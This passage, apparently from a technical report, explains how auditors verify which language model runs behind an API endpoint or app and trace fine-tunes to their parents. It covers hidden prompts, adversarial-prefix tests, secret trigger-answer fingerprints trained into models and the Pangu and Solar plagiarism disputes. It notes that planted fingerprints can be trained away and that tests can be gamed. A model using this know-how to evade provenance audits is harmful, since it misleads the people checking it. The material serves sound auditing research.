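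The denial doesn't explain the evidence, and Parikh's conclusion that the endpoint was running Gemma 4 is much more plausible. The host might have loaded the wrong model by mistake, though, rather than to deceive anyone. Parikh doesn't report who removed the endpoint or why, so its removal can't be taken as an admission. The paper doesn't name the host, though the published transcripts identify it.

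The endpoint's price was between those of the two genuine Maverick hosts, so customers could not have detected the substitution from price. Ordinary customers were also likely to reach the endpoint. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a host, and four came back with the suspect endpoint's token counts. An operator using OpenRouter's default settings could have told its users in good faith that its chatbot ran on Llama when many of the replies came from Gemma.

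### Mismatches with other explanations

The endpoint advertised as Kimi K2.5 answered like the earlier Kimi K2, which doesn't reason before answering. The endpoint's replies had a median length of three tokens and included no reasoning, while Kimi K2.5 reasoned every time at the other hosts. When Parikh turned reasoning off at those hosts, the three that returned usable answers also matched Kimi K2. So the suspect endpoint was probably running Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off, but Parikh's test couldn't rule out Kimi K2, because the two models give the same one-word answers when K2.5 doesn't reason.

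Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers that matched Mistral Small 2603, a later release, in two runs and an older Mistral model in another. Mistral may have been serving a newer model under the old name. Or it may have been running the right model with a hidden prompt, since the endpoint billed for 12 more tokens per message than other hosts did. Token counts couldn't show which explanation was right, because Mistral's service bills the same number of tokens for Small 3.2 and Small 2603.

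The evidence about DeepSeek V4 Flash was harder to interpret. The suspect endpoint matched Qwen 3.8 27B in the first run and Grok 4.5 in the next two, so neither match is reliable. In the first run, the advertised model was also almost as close a match as Qwen. But the endpoint wrote 2,100 to 3,800 tokens of reasoning when asked simple questions about the date and its instructions, while another host's version wrote 42 to 485. The reasoning text included an instruction saying that Google had trained the model, and a discussion of whether it could call itself Gemma.

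The endpoint's final replies still named DeepSeek, and its token counts matched those from DeepSeek's tokenizer, plus 79 extra tokens. Two other hosts also billed for 79 extra tokens, yet their answers matched the right model, so a hidden prompt of that length probably doesn't explain the endpoint's behaviour. Parikh thinks the evidence suggests that the endpoint wasn't running the advertised weights, but doesn't name a substitute.

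### Hidden text in the bill

Extra billed tokens are evidence that something adds text before the customer's message. Parikh could compare 95 endpoints with other hosts of the same model, and 19 of them billed for more tokens than their peers. Fifteen of those 19 matched the advertised model, so added text usually doesn't mean that the model has been substituted. In an earlier, similar check, Wang and colleagues found that 44 per cent of 75 endpoints departed from the model's official message format, some because of a hidden prompt.

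Parikh also asked the models on the panel for today's date, without a system prompt. The question came to 12 billed tokens on GPT-4o, which Parikh used for comparison.

| Model | Input tokens billed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 90 to 93 |
| MiniMax M3 | 181 |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 211 |
| Palmyra X5 | 243 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,247 |

Different tokenizers can account for a difference of a few tokens, but not more than a thousand. From the second request on, 1,152 of Grok 4.7's tokens came from a cache, a temporary store of text the model has already processed, so the added text was the same each time. Parikh couldn't see the text itself. All the requests went through OpenRouter, so the bills don't show whether OpenRouter or the model's developer added it.

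A prompt can contain hidden text even when the bill looks normal. GPT-5, three later GPT models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 gave the correct date every time, although their bills showed only 11 or 12 tokens. A model can't get today's date from its training, so something must have supplied it without adding to the bill.

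## Tracing a fine-tune to its parent model

Wren runs a published model that a contractor fine-tuned, which changed its weights, so a verification test against the parent could fail even if the tester had guessed the parent correctly. To trace the lineage, the tester has to find traits that persist through further training and that an unrelated model wouldn't share.

### What further training changes

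Fine-tuning usually keeps a model's design and adjusts its weights. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Writer made Palmyra x6 from GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Both models have 78 layers, 744 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens, and they differ only in the values of their weights.

Writer also limited how far the new model could drift from its parent. Training minimised a total of the form

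error on the training examples + 0.1 × distance from GLM-5.2,

where the distance measures how much the new model's predictions differ from those of a frozen copy of the parent. A fine-tune made this way should be fairly easy to trace, because its answers to unrelated questions should stay close to the parent's.

Fine-tuning may hardly change a model's weights. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compares GLM-4.5-Air with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of it, using their LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that scale the signals inside each layer. Fine-tuning had changed more than 90 per cent of these numbers in the first three layers, but fewer than 10 per cent from the fourteenth layer on. Even in the first layer, the average change was only about 0.0005.

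A model's answers can change much more than its weights do. Bruckner found that Cogito v2.1, trained from a DeepSeek base, still answered most like three DeepSeek models. But one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, answered more like Qwen models than like any Llama. Bruckner attributes this to heavy later training that overwrote the parent's response patterns. The same could happen to any model trained as heavily as Cursor trained Composer 2.

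### Three reasons for similar answers

Wren's model might answer like X because it started from X's weights. Its developer might instead have trained it on X's answers, which is called distillation. Or the developers of the two models might have used much of the same training text.

A distilled model can pick up X's phrasing and favourite answers without containing any of X's weights.

| How Wren's model relates to X | Answers | Tokenizer | Weights |
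|---|---|---|---|
| Started from X's weights | Usually similar | Usually the same | Strongly correlated |
| Trained on X's answers | Can be very similar | May differ | No close match expected |
| Trained on similar text | Somewhat similar | May differ | No close match expected |

A model can also be trained on answers from a model other than its parent. If the contractor started from Y's weights and trained on X's answers, Wren might answer like X. Du and colleagues say that training on an outside expert's text moves a model far from its usual behavior. To limit this, Writer gave a student model only an outline of each expert solution, with the figures and the final answer removed, and trained on the solutions the student then wrote.

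Similar answers don't show which of two models came first either, but release dates and training records can help settle that.

### Tests that use only the answers

*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a lineage test that prompts the suspect model into making mistakes. The tester needs the suspected parent's weights, but only chat access to the suspect.

The tester starts with an easy question, such as "Where does the sun rise?", and picks a wrong answer, such as "north". A program then searches for a string of word fragments that, when placed before the question, makes the parent give the wrong answer. The string has to be close to nonsense, because a plain statement that the sun rises in the north might mislead any model.

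The tester sends many such questions to the suspect model and counts the planned mistakes. The tester also sends them to unrelated models to measure how often those mistakes occur by chance. If the suspect makes far more of them than the unrelated models do, it may well descend from the parent.

Jin and colleagues tried this with two parents, Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B, and several fine-tuned and unrelated models. It worked much more often on the fine-tunes than on the unrelated models. They call a high success rate only a preliminary indication that a model is a fine-tune, which is sensible because they tested only two parents, both small. An app like Wren may also block nonsense strings.

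*Reading Between the Lines* uses ordinary questions instead. In its method, ZeroPrint, the tester sends each question along with several variants that replace some words with others of similar meaning. The tester then converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and estimates how strongly each change in wording affects the answer, and these estimates form the model's fingerprint.

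The reasoning behind ZeroPrint is that sensitivities contain more information about the weights than answers do. The paper illustrates this with a single unit of a neural network, which turns an input X into an output Y = f(WX + K), where W is a weight, K is a constant and f is a function that bends the result. The output depends on W only through f, which can flatten differences. The slope of the output is

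dY/dX = W f′(WX + K),

so W also multiplies the result directly. The proof covers only this simplified unit and relies on an approximation, so the evidence for whole language models has to come from experiments. On LeafBench, a benchmark for detecting copied models, ZeroPrint did better than earlier black-box methods. The paper still describes tracing lineage from answers alone as challenging.

Error rates vary widely between families. The table uses each model's nearest neighbour in Bruckner's test as a guess at its family.

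| Family | Models | Share with a neighbour from their own family | Share of guesses naming this family that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 12 | 83% | 100% |
| Mistral | 16 | 81% | 87% |
| Llama | 12 | 58% | 88% |
| Qwen | 30 | 73% | 50% |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 75% | 46% |

Guessing a model's family from its nearest neighbour was always correct when the neighbour was a GLM model, but wrong half the time when it was a Qwen model. Some of those errors may not be real, because Bruckner took the family labels from developers' documentation, and a developer might not have disclosed that its model was built on Qwen. Even so, a Qwen nearest neighbour is weak evidence of descent unless the two models are unusually close.

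### Palmyra X5 and Qwen

Palmyra X5, the predecessor of x6, is unusually close to a Qwen model. Writer (2025) launched it on 28 April 2025 as its "newest and most advanced foundation model". In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer states that X5 is "not dependent on or derived from any model". Stanford gives a point for answering that question, which doesn't mean that anyone checked the answer.

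Parikh compared X5 with 93 other models on the 96 one-word questions. The closest was Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507, which has public weights, and X5 was in turn the closest model to Qwen3 235B. X5's answers favoured Qwen3 235B over the next candidate by an average factor of about ten per question.

Bruckner found the same pair using different questions and a different measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence.

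| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers (median) | 0.140 |
| Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B | 0.141 |
| One model at two different hosts (median) | 0.227 |
| Two different models (median) | 0.463 |

The distance between X5 and Qwen3 235B was therefore about what Bruckner would expect from sampling the same model twice, and smaller than the typical distance between the same model on two hosts. Similar training text is unlikely to explain such a close match.

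Parikh points out that the results don't prove that X5 descends from Qwen3 235B. Extensive distillation might produce the same answers. Both researchers also accessed X5 through OpenRouter in mid-2026, so an error or substitution there could have affected both studies. Parikh adds that the hidden text suggested by X5's token bills may be shaping its answers.

The dates and sizes raise further doubts that X5 is a simple fine-tune of the Qwen model. The "2507" in the Qwen model's name appears to mean July 2025, about three months after X5's launch. Writer also told Stanford that X5 has 456 billion parameters, while the Qwen model's name indicates 235 billion, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size. If Writer has replaced the model behind the X5 name since launch, its statement to Stanford and the test results could both be right, because they would describe different models.

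Writer's other models don't settle which base X5 uses. Du and colleagues name GLM-5.2 as the base of x6, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the same at its release, but a company can change bases between versions. Writer's *Announcing Palmyra mini* says the small Palmyra-mini models started from bases with Qwen's architecture. That shows Writer has been willing to build on such models and to say so, but it isn't evidence about X5's base.

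An easy next step would be to compare X5's token counts with those of Qwen3 235B, but only the weights or Writer's training records could establish X5's origin.

### Comparing weights and activations

A tester who has both models' weights can compare those instead of the models' answers. *Reading Between the Lines* cites a study in which such methods detected copied models almost perfectly. But a badly chosen similarity measure can make any two models look related.

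Suppose that the same part of three models contains these four weights.

| Model | Weights | Cosine similarity to X | Correlation with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80, 1.00, 0.90, 1.10 | | |
| A fine-tune of X | 0.81, 1.00, 0.90, 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An unrelated model | 1.00, 1.10, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is high for both models here because all the weights are positive and close to 1. Correlation subtracts each list's average first, so it measures whether the same positions are high or low in both lists, and only the fine-tune shares X's pattern.

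An independence test turns such a comparison into a p-value. Rearranging the units inside a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. If two models began training from separate random weights, their units should match no better in the original order than after a shuffle. If the original order matches better than almost all of several thousand shuffles, the models probably share a starting point. Someone hiding a copy could rearrange the units, so the tester may have to realign them before running the test.

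A tester can also compare activations, the numbers that each layer produces while processing a text. Sionic AI recommends REEF, a method of this kind, for judging whether one model derives from another. The tester gives both models the same texts and works out which texts produce similar activations in each model. REEF then uses a measure called centred kernel alignment to score how closely the two patterns of similarity match. The score doesn't depend on the order of the units, and the layers compared can differ in size. Models trained on similar data may also match to some extent, so the tester needs scores from unrelated models as a baseline.

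### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei published its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025. An anonymous account called HonestAGI then accused the company of building it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that the accusation appeared on GitHub on 4 July and that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected it the next day.

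The accusation rested on the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). The method uses four matrices from the attention part of each layer, which relates words to one another. It calculates the standard deviation of each matrix's weights, a measure of how widely they vary, and compares how that figure changes from layer to layer in different models. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the correlation between Pangu's and Qwen's patterns was 0.927.

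The 0.927 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method reduces each matrix to a single number. Two independent models could have similar profiles if, for example, the spread of their weights grew in the same way through the layers. The paper compared Pangu with 13 other models, but nine were Qwen models and three were from the Llama line, so it offers few unrelated models for judging how unusual 0.927 is.

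Pangu has 72 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 14 billion, so Huawei couldn't have produced Pangu by ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen. It would have had to copy parts of Qwen into a larger design and continue training. That is possible, but the correlation alone isn't enough to prove it.

HonestAGI's other evidence was a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but a company can do that and still train its own weights. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged using other open-source code.

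Huawei said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips rather than continuing to train another company's model. The GitHub account that claimed Pangu contains Qwen's weights later deleted its analysis, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Neither the deletion nor Huawei's denial disproves the claim, but the published evidence is too weak to establish it.

### Upstage's Solar and Zhipu's GLM

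A similar accusation in South Korea collapsed within three days. Upstage had developed Solar Open 100B for a government project that required teams to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Sionic AI's chief executive, Ko Seok-hyun, claimed that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had found 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights.

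Upstage held a public session the next day and streamed it on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The checkpoints were the most useful evidence because a complete series can show a model developing from random weights. Kim also argued that LayerNorm weights have high cosine similarity even between unrelated models.

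Two of Kim's other arguments, as Digital Today reported them, were weaker. Kim said that the disputed weights made up only 0.0004 per cent of Solar and that the remaining 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models. The small share shows how little Ko had compared, but not that the rest is different. Kim also said that Solar and GLM shared about 80,000 vocabulary items, or 41 per cent, while tokenizers of the same family share more than 70 per cent. The overlap is 41 per cent of Solar's vocabulary but a little over half of GLM's, which is smaller. Either figure suggests that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but a developer can change the tokenizer and keep other weights.

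Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking further. Sionic AI then repeated the analysis using correlation. For each pair, the table gives its results for the layer with the highest cosine similarity.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and its fine-tune INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Microsoft's Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
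| Microsoft's Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

By this measure, Solar is no closer to GLM than the independent model Phi is. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, in case someone had copied layers and changed their order. The average correlation was 0.013 for layers in the same position and 0.011 for the others, so there was no sign of copied layers.

Sionic AI is right that LayerNorm weights alone aren't enough to determine whether one model derives from another, because they make up so little of a model. But Ko's claim rested mainly on those weights, and the corrected analysis removed that support. Together with the training records, this makes Upstage's account much more convincing.

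### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can make a model easier to trace by training it to give secret answers to secret questions. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) describes one such method from Microsoft. Someone who suspects that a chatbot descends from the model can ask the developer to test the chatbot with those questions.

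The developer writes ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Absolutely". The questions are either strings of random tokens or natural questions that users are unlikely to ask. A hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can practically predict or control, assigns an answer to each question. The calculation includes all ten questions and the full list of answers, so changing any question changes all the assignments. This makes it hard for someone to notice a few odd answers in another company's model and pass them off as a fingerprint.

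The developer then trains the model on these pairs. The training data surrounds the questions with random text and varies the system prompt, so that the model still gives the secret answers after an operator has configured it. It also includes ordinary questions with the model's original answers, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

A suspect model passes if it gives at least two of the ten assigned answers. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each one, so it would pass about once in 22,000 tests. This figure applies only if the developer fixed the questions in advance, because someone who could try thousands of sets of questions would eventually find one that an unrelated model passed by luck.

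The low threshold also helps the fingerprint survive fine-tuning. If each secret answer has a 90 per cent chance of appearing, the model is almost certain to pass. If fine-tuning cut that chance to 30 per cent, the model would still pass about 85 per cent of the time, assuming the answers are independent. At 10 per cent, it would pass only about a quarter of the time.

Russinovich and colleagues planted fingerprints in four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Before further training, the models gave the secret answers with a probability of 94 to 100 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned them on general instructions and medical conversations. Heavy fine-tuning weakened the fingerprints, which survived in most cases but not all, so a missing fingerprint does not prove that a model has a different parent.

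Planted fingerprints can also help distinguish descent from distillation. A model trained on X's ordinary answers probably wouldn't learn the secret ones, because the secret questions would almost never be in its training data. But the developer has to plant the fingerprint before release, and using it in public can reveal the questions. Jin and colleagues note that someone who knows them can train the model to stop giving the secret answers.

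To test Wren this way, an investigator would need the developer's help and an app that passed the questions on unchanged. A successful test would link Wren to the fingerprinted model, but several companies might have trained the weights further between that model and Wren. When two companies both claim a model, Russinovich and colleagues suggest checking the earliest public version for their fingerprints.

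### What outsiders can learn about the fine-tuning

If a tester knows that Wren descends from X, they can ask both models the same questions and compare the answers. Greater affection or fewer refusals from Wren might suggest what the contractor was trying to achieve. But Larkfield's system prompt could have the same effects, and a tester using only the app can't remove it.

With both sets of weights, an expert can measure how much each layer changed. The expert can also run the two models under the same prompt, so any difference in behaviour comes from the weights. Neither comparison produces a list of the documents the contractor used.

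A fine-tuned model can sometimes recite part of its training data. If Wren can recite a long private text that X can't, Wren probably learned it during fine-tuning, unless Larkfield supplied it through the system prompt or a search tool. Failure to recite a text is only weak evidence that Wren wasn't trained on it, because models don't memorise most of their training data.

Du and colleagues' report on Palmyra x6 gives training details that outsiders would struggle to discover. Writer used 12 private datasets, including financial research, medical tasks and coding. Some of the prompts came from its own experts and some from outside test collections, and models generated all the answers. x6 is good at using software tools, but that skill could come from Writer's fine-tuning or from the base model, GLM-5.2. The report mainly compares x6 with Writer's previous default model, so the results combine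 the effects of a newer base and the fine-tuning. To separate them, a tester would have to run GLM-5.2 on the same tasks.

A tester might find a memorised conversation or a pattern of clinging replies. But outside tests can't establish whether Larkfield's contractor had users' permission to train on their private conversations, or whether anyone meant Wren to encourage dependence. That evidence would have to come from the contractor's contracts, datasets and internal messages.

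## How often the tests are wrong

Most hosting services probably run the model they advertise, so even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms. Bruckner's one-word test wrongly fails 7.3 per cent of genuine services and wrongly passes 7.3 per cent of substitutes. Suppose a tester uses it on 1,000 services, and 50 of them (5 per cent) have substituted another model. About 46 of those 50 fail, but so do about 69 of the 950 honest services. The chance that a failed service has really substituted a model is

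(0.05 × 0.927) / (0.05 × 0.927 + 0.95 × 0.073) = 0.40.

The tester then gives the failed services another check with the same error rate. If the two checks are independent, an honest service that failed one is no more likely than any other to fail the next. About 43 of the substitutes fail again, along with about 5 of the honest services, and the chance rises to

(0.05 × 0.927²) / (0.05 × 0.927² + 0.95 × 0.073²) = 0.89.

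| Share of services that substitute | One failed check is right | Two independent failed checks are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 62% |
| 5% | 40% | 89% |
| 20% | 76% | 98% |
| 46% | 92% | 99% |

A failed check is therefore much stronger evidence against some services than others. In Parikh's audit of hosts on OpenRouter, 4 of 96 endpoints didn't match their advertised model, and only one clearly ran another company's model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers, and 11 failed identification. Both figures come from imperfect tests, so they are only a rough guide to which row applies.

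The 7.3 per cent false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because Bruckner compared only 165 models with themselves and got about a dozen false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 per cent. At 12 per cent, a single failed check in the example would be right only 29 per cent of the time.

Two checks are rarely independent, because whatever made an honest service fail one is often still present during the next. A hidden prompt is the best-measured example of such a cause.

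### Hidden prompts

Wang and colleagues gave five small open models three different system messages and compared each model with itself running without one. The weights never changed, so whenever a test reported a different model, it was a false alarm. Two of the tests, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test, compare text. The second is based on how the endpoint's answers rank in likelihood under the genuine model. Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, compares a model's choice of tools.

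| System message | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based uniformity test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 rejected | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 67% | 53% | 7% |

The two text tests often made the same mistake. Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected a model in ten of the 15 trials, and the rank-based test also rejected it in seven of those ten. Suppose that an honest service that fails one check has a 70 per cent chance of failing the next, instead of 7.3 per cent. In the example of 1,000 services, about 49 of the 69 wrongly failed services would fail again, so the extra check would add very little, and two failed checks would be right only 47 per cent of the time.

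AgentProv avoids most of these errors by looking at which tools a model chooses and ignoring how it words its answers. A tool is an outside function that a model can call, such as one that sends an email. The tester describes several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and makes a neutral request that any of them could fulfil. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and a short system prompt seldom changes them. The tester sets up 20 of these situations and repeats each one 50 times, changing the order of the tools each time so that a preference for the first one listed can't affect the result.

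The score is the squared distance between two sets of choices,

T = Σ (r − s)²,

where r and s are the shares of all 1,000 choices that went to a particular tool at the reference and at the endpoint. If the reference chose one email tool 40 times and the endpoint chose it 25 times, that tool adds (0.040 − 0.025)², or 0.000225, to the total. The tester judges the score by shuffling labels, as in Model Equality Testing, and rejects the endpoint if it scores higher than 95 per cent of the shuffles.

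In trials with 36 open models, AgentProv distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs and never flagged a model as different from itself. It costs less than a dollar per endpoint. Larkfield could use it to check its hosting firm, but a Wren subscriber couldn't, because the app doesn't let users define tools.

The 7 per cent false-alarm rate is encouraging, but it comes from one rejection in 15 trials, all with models under two billion parameters. The test wrongly rejected Gemma-3-1B with the customer-service prompt, which changed the format of the model's tool calls. Both text tests also rejected that model under the same prompt, so a test of a different kind of behaviour can still make the same error.

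Wang and colleagues also ran the three tests on nine OpenRouter endpoints. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test two and Model Equality Testing one. Five of the nine billed for extra tokens, a sign of hidden prompts, and AgentProv accepted four of those five. This fits the idea that the text tests were picking up the prompts, but only the hosts know what the endpoints were running. All three tests rejected the endpoint for Mistral Nemo, which showed no sign of a hidden prompt, so it is the strongest candidate for a real difference.

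System prompts also make models harder to identify. Parikh tested 14 models with no system prompt, with a generic one and with one that set up a persona called Ava, then compared the results with reference profiles collected without a system prompt.

| Questions asked | No system prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | Ava persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, twice each | 66% | 60% | 56% |
| 20, twice each | 90% | 82% | 74% |
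| 31, twice each | 98% | 89% | 86% |
| 31, four times each | 100% | 94% | 91% |

The prompts lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points, and collecting more answers recovered much of the loss. A tester with programming access can also send the same system prompt to the endpoint and the reference. On many services this replaces the host's default prompt. When Parikh tried it on the suspect Kimi K2.5 endpoint, the number of unexplained tokens in the bill fell from 19 to 1. At two other suspect endpoints the extra tokens remained, so the tester should check the bill to confirm that the hidden text has gone.

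### Identical requests with different answers

A model can answer the same request differently even when nobody has changed anything. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked a model to rank ten candidate solutions to each of a set of arithmetic problems, with the temperature at zero to remove deliberate randomness. At least 24 hours later, they sent 100 of the requests again, byte for byte, and only 78 produced the same ranking. They had preregistered the study, fixing the method and a pass mark of 99 before collecting the data. The service reported the same model name and other details both times.

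Zhu and Zhang later ruled out the delay as the cause by sending the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. The median agreement was 0.805 between runs on the same day and 0.800 between runs on different days. Models from four providers had same-day medians between 0.74 and 0.88.

One possible cause is server load. A host processes many customers' requests together, and the batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic. Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own server, with software meant to prevent this. Agreement was 0.987 when the server was quiet and 0.893 when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Load alone can therefore produce instability of roughly this size, though Zhu and Zhang don't claim that it explains the commercial services' results.

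The figure of 0.78 understates how stable the answers were, because swapping any two of the ten candidates counted as a disagreement. The top candidate was the same in 95 of the 100 repeats, and 98.6 per cent of pairs of candidates kept their order. One-word tests also allow for some variation, since they compare how often each answer appears. These fluctuations can still affect them, though, and Parikh notes that the effect is largest for answers with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the contested answers that distinguish one model from another.

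A tester should therefore never treat two different replies to one request as evidence of two models. The tester should first measure how much the endpoint's replies vary when a request is repeated, and then combine several answers. In a simulation based on their measurements, Zhu and Zhang merged repeated rankings into one. Two merged rankings were identical 94 per cent of the time when each combined three runs, and 98 per cent when each combined five.

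### Routers and mixed references

Answers can also vary between hosts of the same model. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts, each pair advertising the same model. In ten pairs, the two hosts' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5 per cent of pairs of different models. Some of these hosts may have substituted another model, but numerical precision and serving software can also change the answers.

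The 7.3 per cent error rate doesn't include this variation, because Bruckner calculated it by comparing two halves of one model's answers from the same collection. When the reference came from a different host, the test's AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, that AUC corresponds to an error rate of about 20 per cent. In the example, a failed check would then be right only about 17 per cent of the time.

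A router that spreads a tester's messages over several hosts can also hide a substitute model. If the router sends 40 per cent of messages to another model, the frequency of each answer moves only 40 per cent of the way towards that model's frequency. A squared distance, such as the one AgentProv uses, is then 0.4², or 16 per cent, of what a complete swap would produce.

A reference profile can also be a mixture, because it may include answers from the endpoint being tested. Parikh estimated that the suspect endpoint supplied 0.5 per cent of the profile for Llama 4 Maverick, 2 per cent for Kimi K2.5, 10 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 17 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2. This contamination makes a bad endpoint look more like the genuine model. Parikh rebuilt the profiles from other hosts' answers and could rescore 91 of the matching endpoints. Of these, 90 still matched, and the other missed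 by a very small margin.

Testers with programming access can avoid most of this by choosing the host for each request, turning off automatic switching and recording which host answered. A Wren user can't do any of these and can only check whether the answers fall into two distinct groups.

### Models missing from the list

Parikh's method has no tested way to answer "none of these", so it assigns an unfamiliar model to its nearest relative.

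Richardeau and colleagues tested one in FLIPS. They ask a model for a random sequence of 500 symbols drawn from a pair, such as "car" and "sun". Models are bad at this. For most pairs, the two symbols were about equally likely at fewer than a quarter of the steps, so the next symbol usually depended on the model's biases rather than on chance. FLIPS converts each sequence to zeros and ones and calculates 57 statistics, including how often the symbol changes and how long the runs last. A classifier learns which statistics go with which configuration.

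To learn to recognise configurations that aren't on its list, FLIPS removes some known configurations, trains a classifier on the rest and records the classifier's scores for the removed ones. Richardeau and colleagues set the threshold so that FLIPS flagged half of these simulated cases as unlisted. It then flagged only 41 per cent of the configurations that were actually unlisted.

In 1,000 tests under these conditions, about 96 would involve an unlisted configuration. FLIPS would flag about 172 tests, but only about 39 of those flags would be right. It would give a wrong name to the other 57 unlisted configurations. Its flags would still be right more than twice as often as flags assigned at random.

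The task was especially hard because most of the missing configurations closely resembled one on the list. In 91 per cent of these cases, the classifier's best match differed from the true configuration in only one respect, such as the system prompt. When every missing configuration differed from the listed ones in at least two respects, the detector's AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.85. An unfamiliar base model may therefore be easier to detect than a new prompt on a familiar one.

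The original version of the paper reported much higher accuracy, 96 per cent when every configuration was on the list and 90 per cent when some were missing. Three researchers at another laboratory then reported an error. Some statistics couldn't be calculated for every sequence, and the software had filled each gap with the average for that configuration, using the test data as well as the training data, so the filled-in number indicated the right answer. Without these averages, accuracy from eight sequences fell from 96 to 25 per cent. Richardeau and colleagues published a correction and improved the method, which now reaches 60 per cent from eight sequences. The old figures still appear in their abstract on the conference's website and in Parikh's paper.

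### Guessing the maker of Ox Alpha

A newly released model can't be on anyone's list. Ox Alpha, for example, appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 without a developer's name. tbreak reported that it was free for a week and that most guesses were that it came from China. OpenRouter said only that it came from "a third-party provider who has chosen to remain anonymous". Five days later nobody had claimed it, according to Euronews' *Mysterious, ultra-powerful AI system emerges as China closes in on the West* (2026).

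On 26 August, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Bloomberg that Ox Alpha was a new version of its GLM model and said it would release the weights that night. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* adds that researchers had already fingerprinted the model and found a narrow censorship blacklist.

The public guess was right but broad, since several Chinese companies could have built such a model and a censorship list would fit any of them. Zhipu's statement is much better evidence because it named the model family, and outsiders could easily have exposed a false claim once they could compare the released weights with Ox Alpha's answers.

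Zhipu was also a reasonable suspect because of an earlier anonymous model on OpenRouter, Pony Alpha, in February 2026. According to *GLM-5* (2026), people wondered whether it was DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.2 or a version of Claude before the evidence pointed to Zhipu. Its replies to certain prompts identified it as GLM, its style resembled earlier GLM models, and it appeared when Zhipu was due to release GLM-5. Another developer's model could have picked up the name and style from training on GLM's answers, but such training wouldn't explain the release date, so the date was a more independent clue.

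Two correct guesses aren't enough to estimate an error rate, because nobody has counted the wrong guesses about these models and people are more likely to remember the right ones.

### A testing protocol

The errors above have different causes, but a tester can limit most of them by deciding certain things before sending any messages. No protocol removes them all, and a provider who knows a test may be able to pass it.

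1. Write down the claim, the measure and the threshold. Zhu and Zhang's 100 repeated requests could have supported a figure of 78, 95 or 98.6 per cent, depending on what counted as agreement. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could have called the same model unstable or almost perfectly stable.

2. Try the threshold on known cases before fixing it. Zhu and Zhang recommend one that a sound system passes at least 90 per cent of the time and a faulty one at most 10 per cent. They hadn't done this themselves, and a trial with about 2 per cent of their requests would have shown that their pass marks were out of reach. A tester who plans to check many endpoints also needs a stricter threshold for each. At the usual 5 per cent level, 96 honest endpoints would produce about five false alarms.

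3. Leave room for an inconclusive result. In Parikh's audit, the three weakest matches led the next model by 0.12 to 0.24 per question on the logarithmic scale, and the suspect DeepSeek endpoint trailed by 0.25. The Maverick endpoint trailed by 7.0. A rule with a single cut-off at zero would treat DeepSeek and Maverick alike.

4. Keep some data untouched until the method is final. The tester shouldn't use these answers to choose questions, set thresholds or fill in missing values. The FLIPS error shows how much a small leak can matter, even in a paper that a leading conference had accepted.

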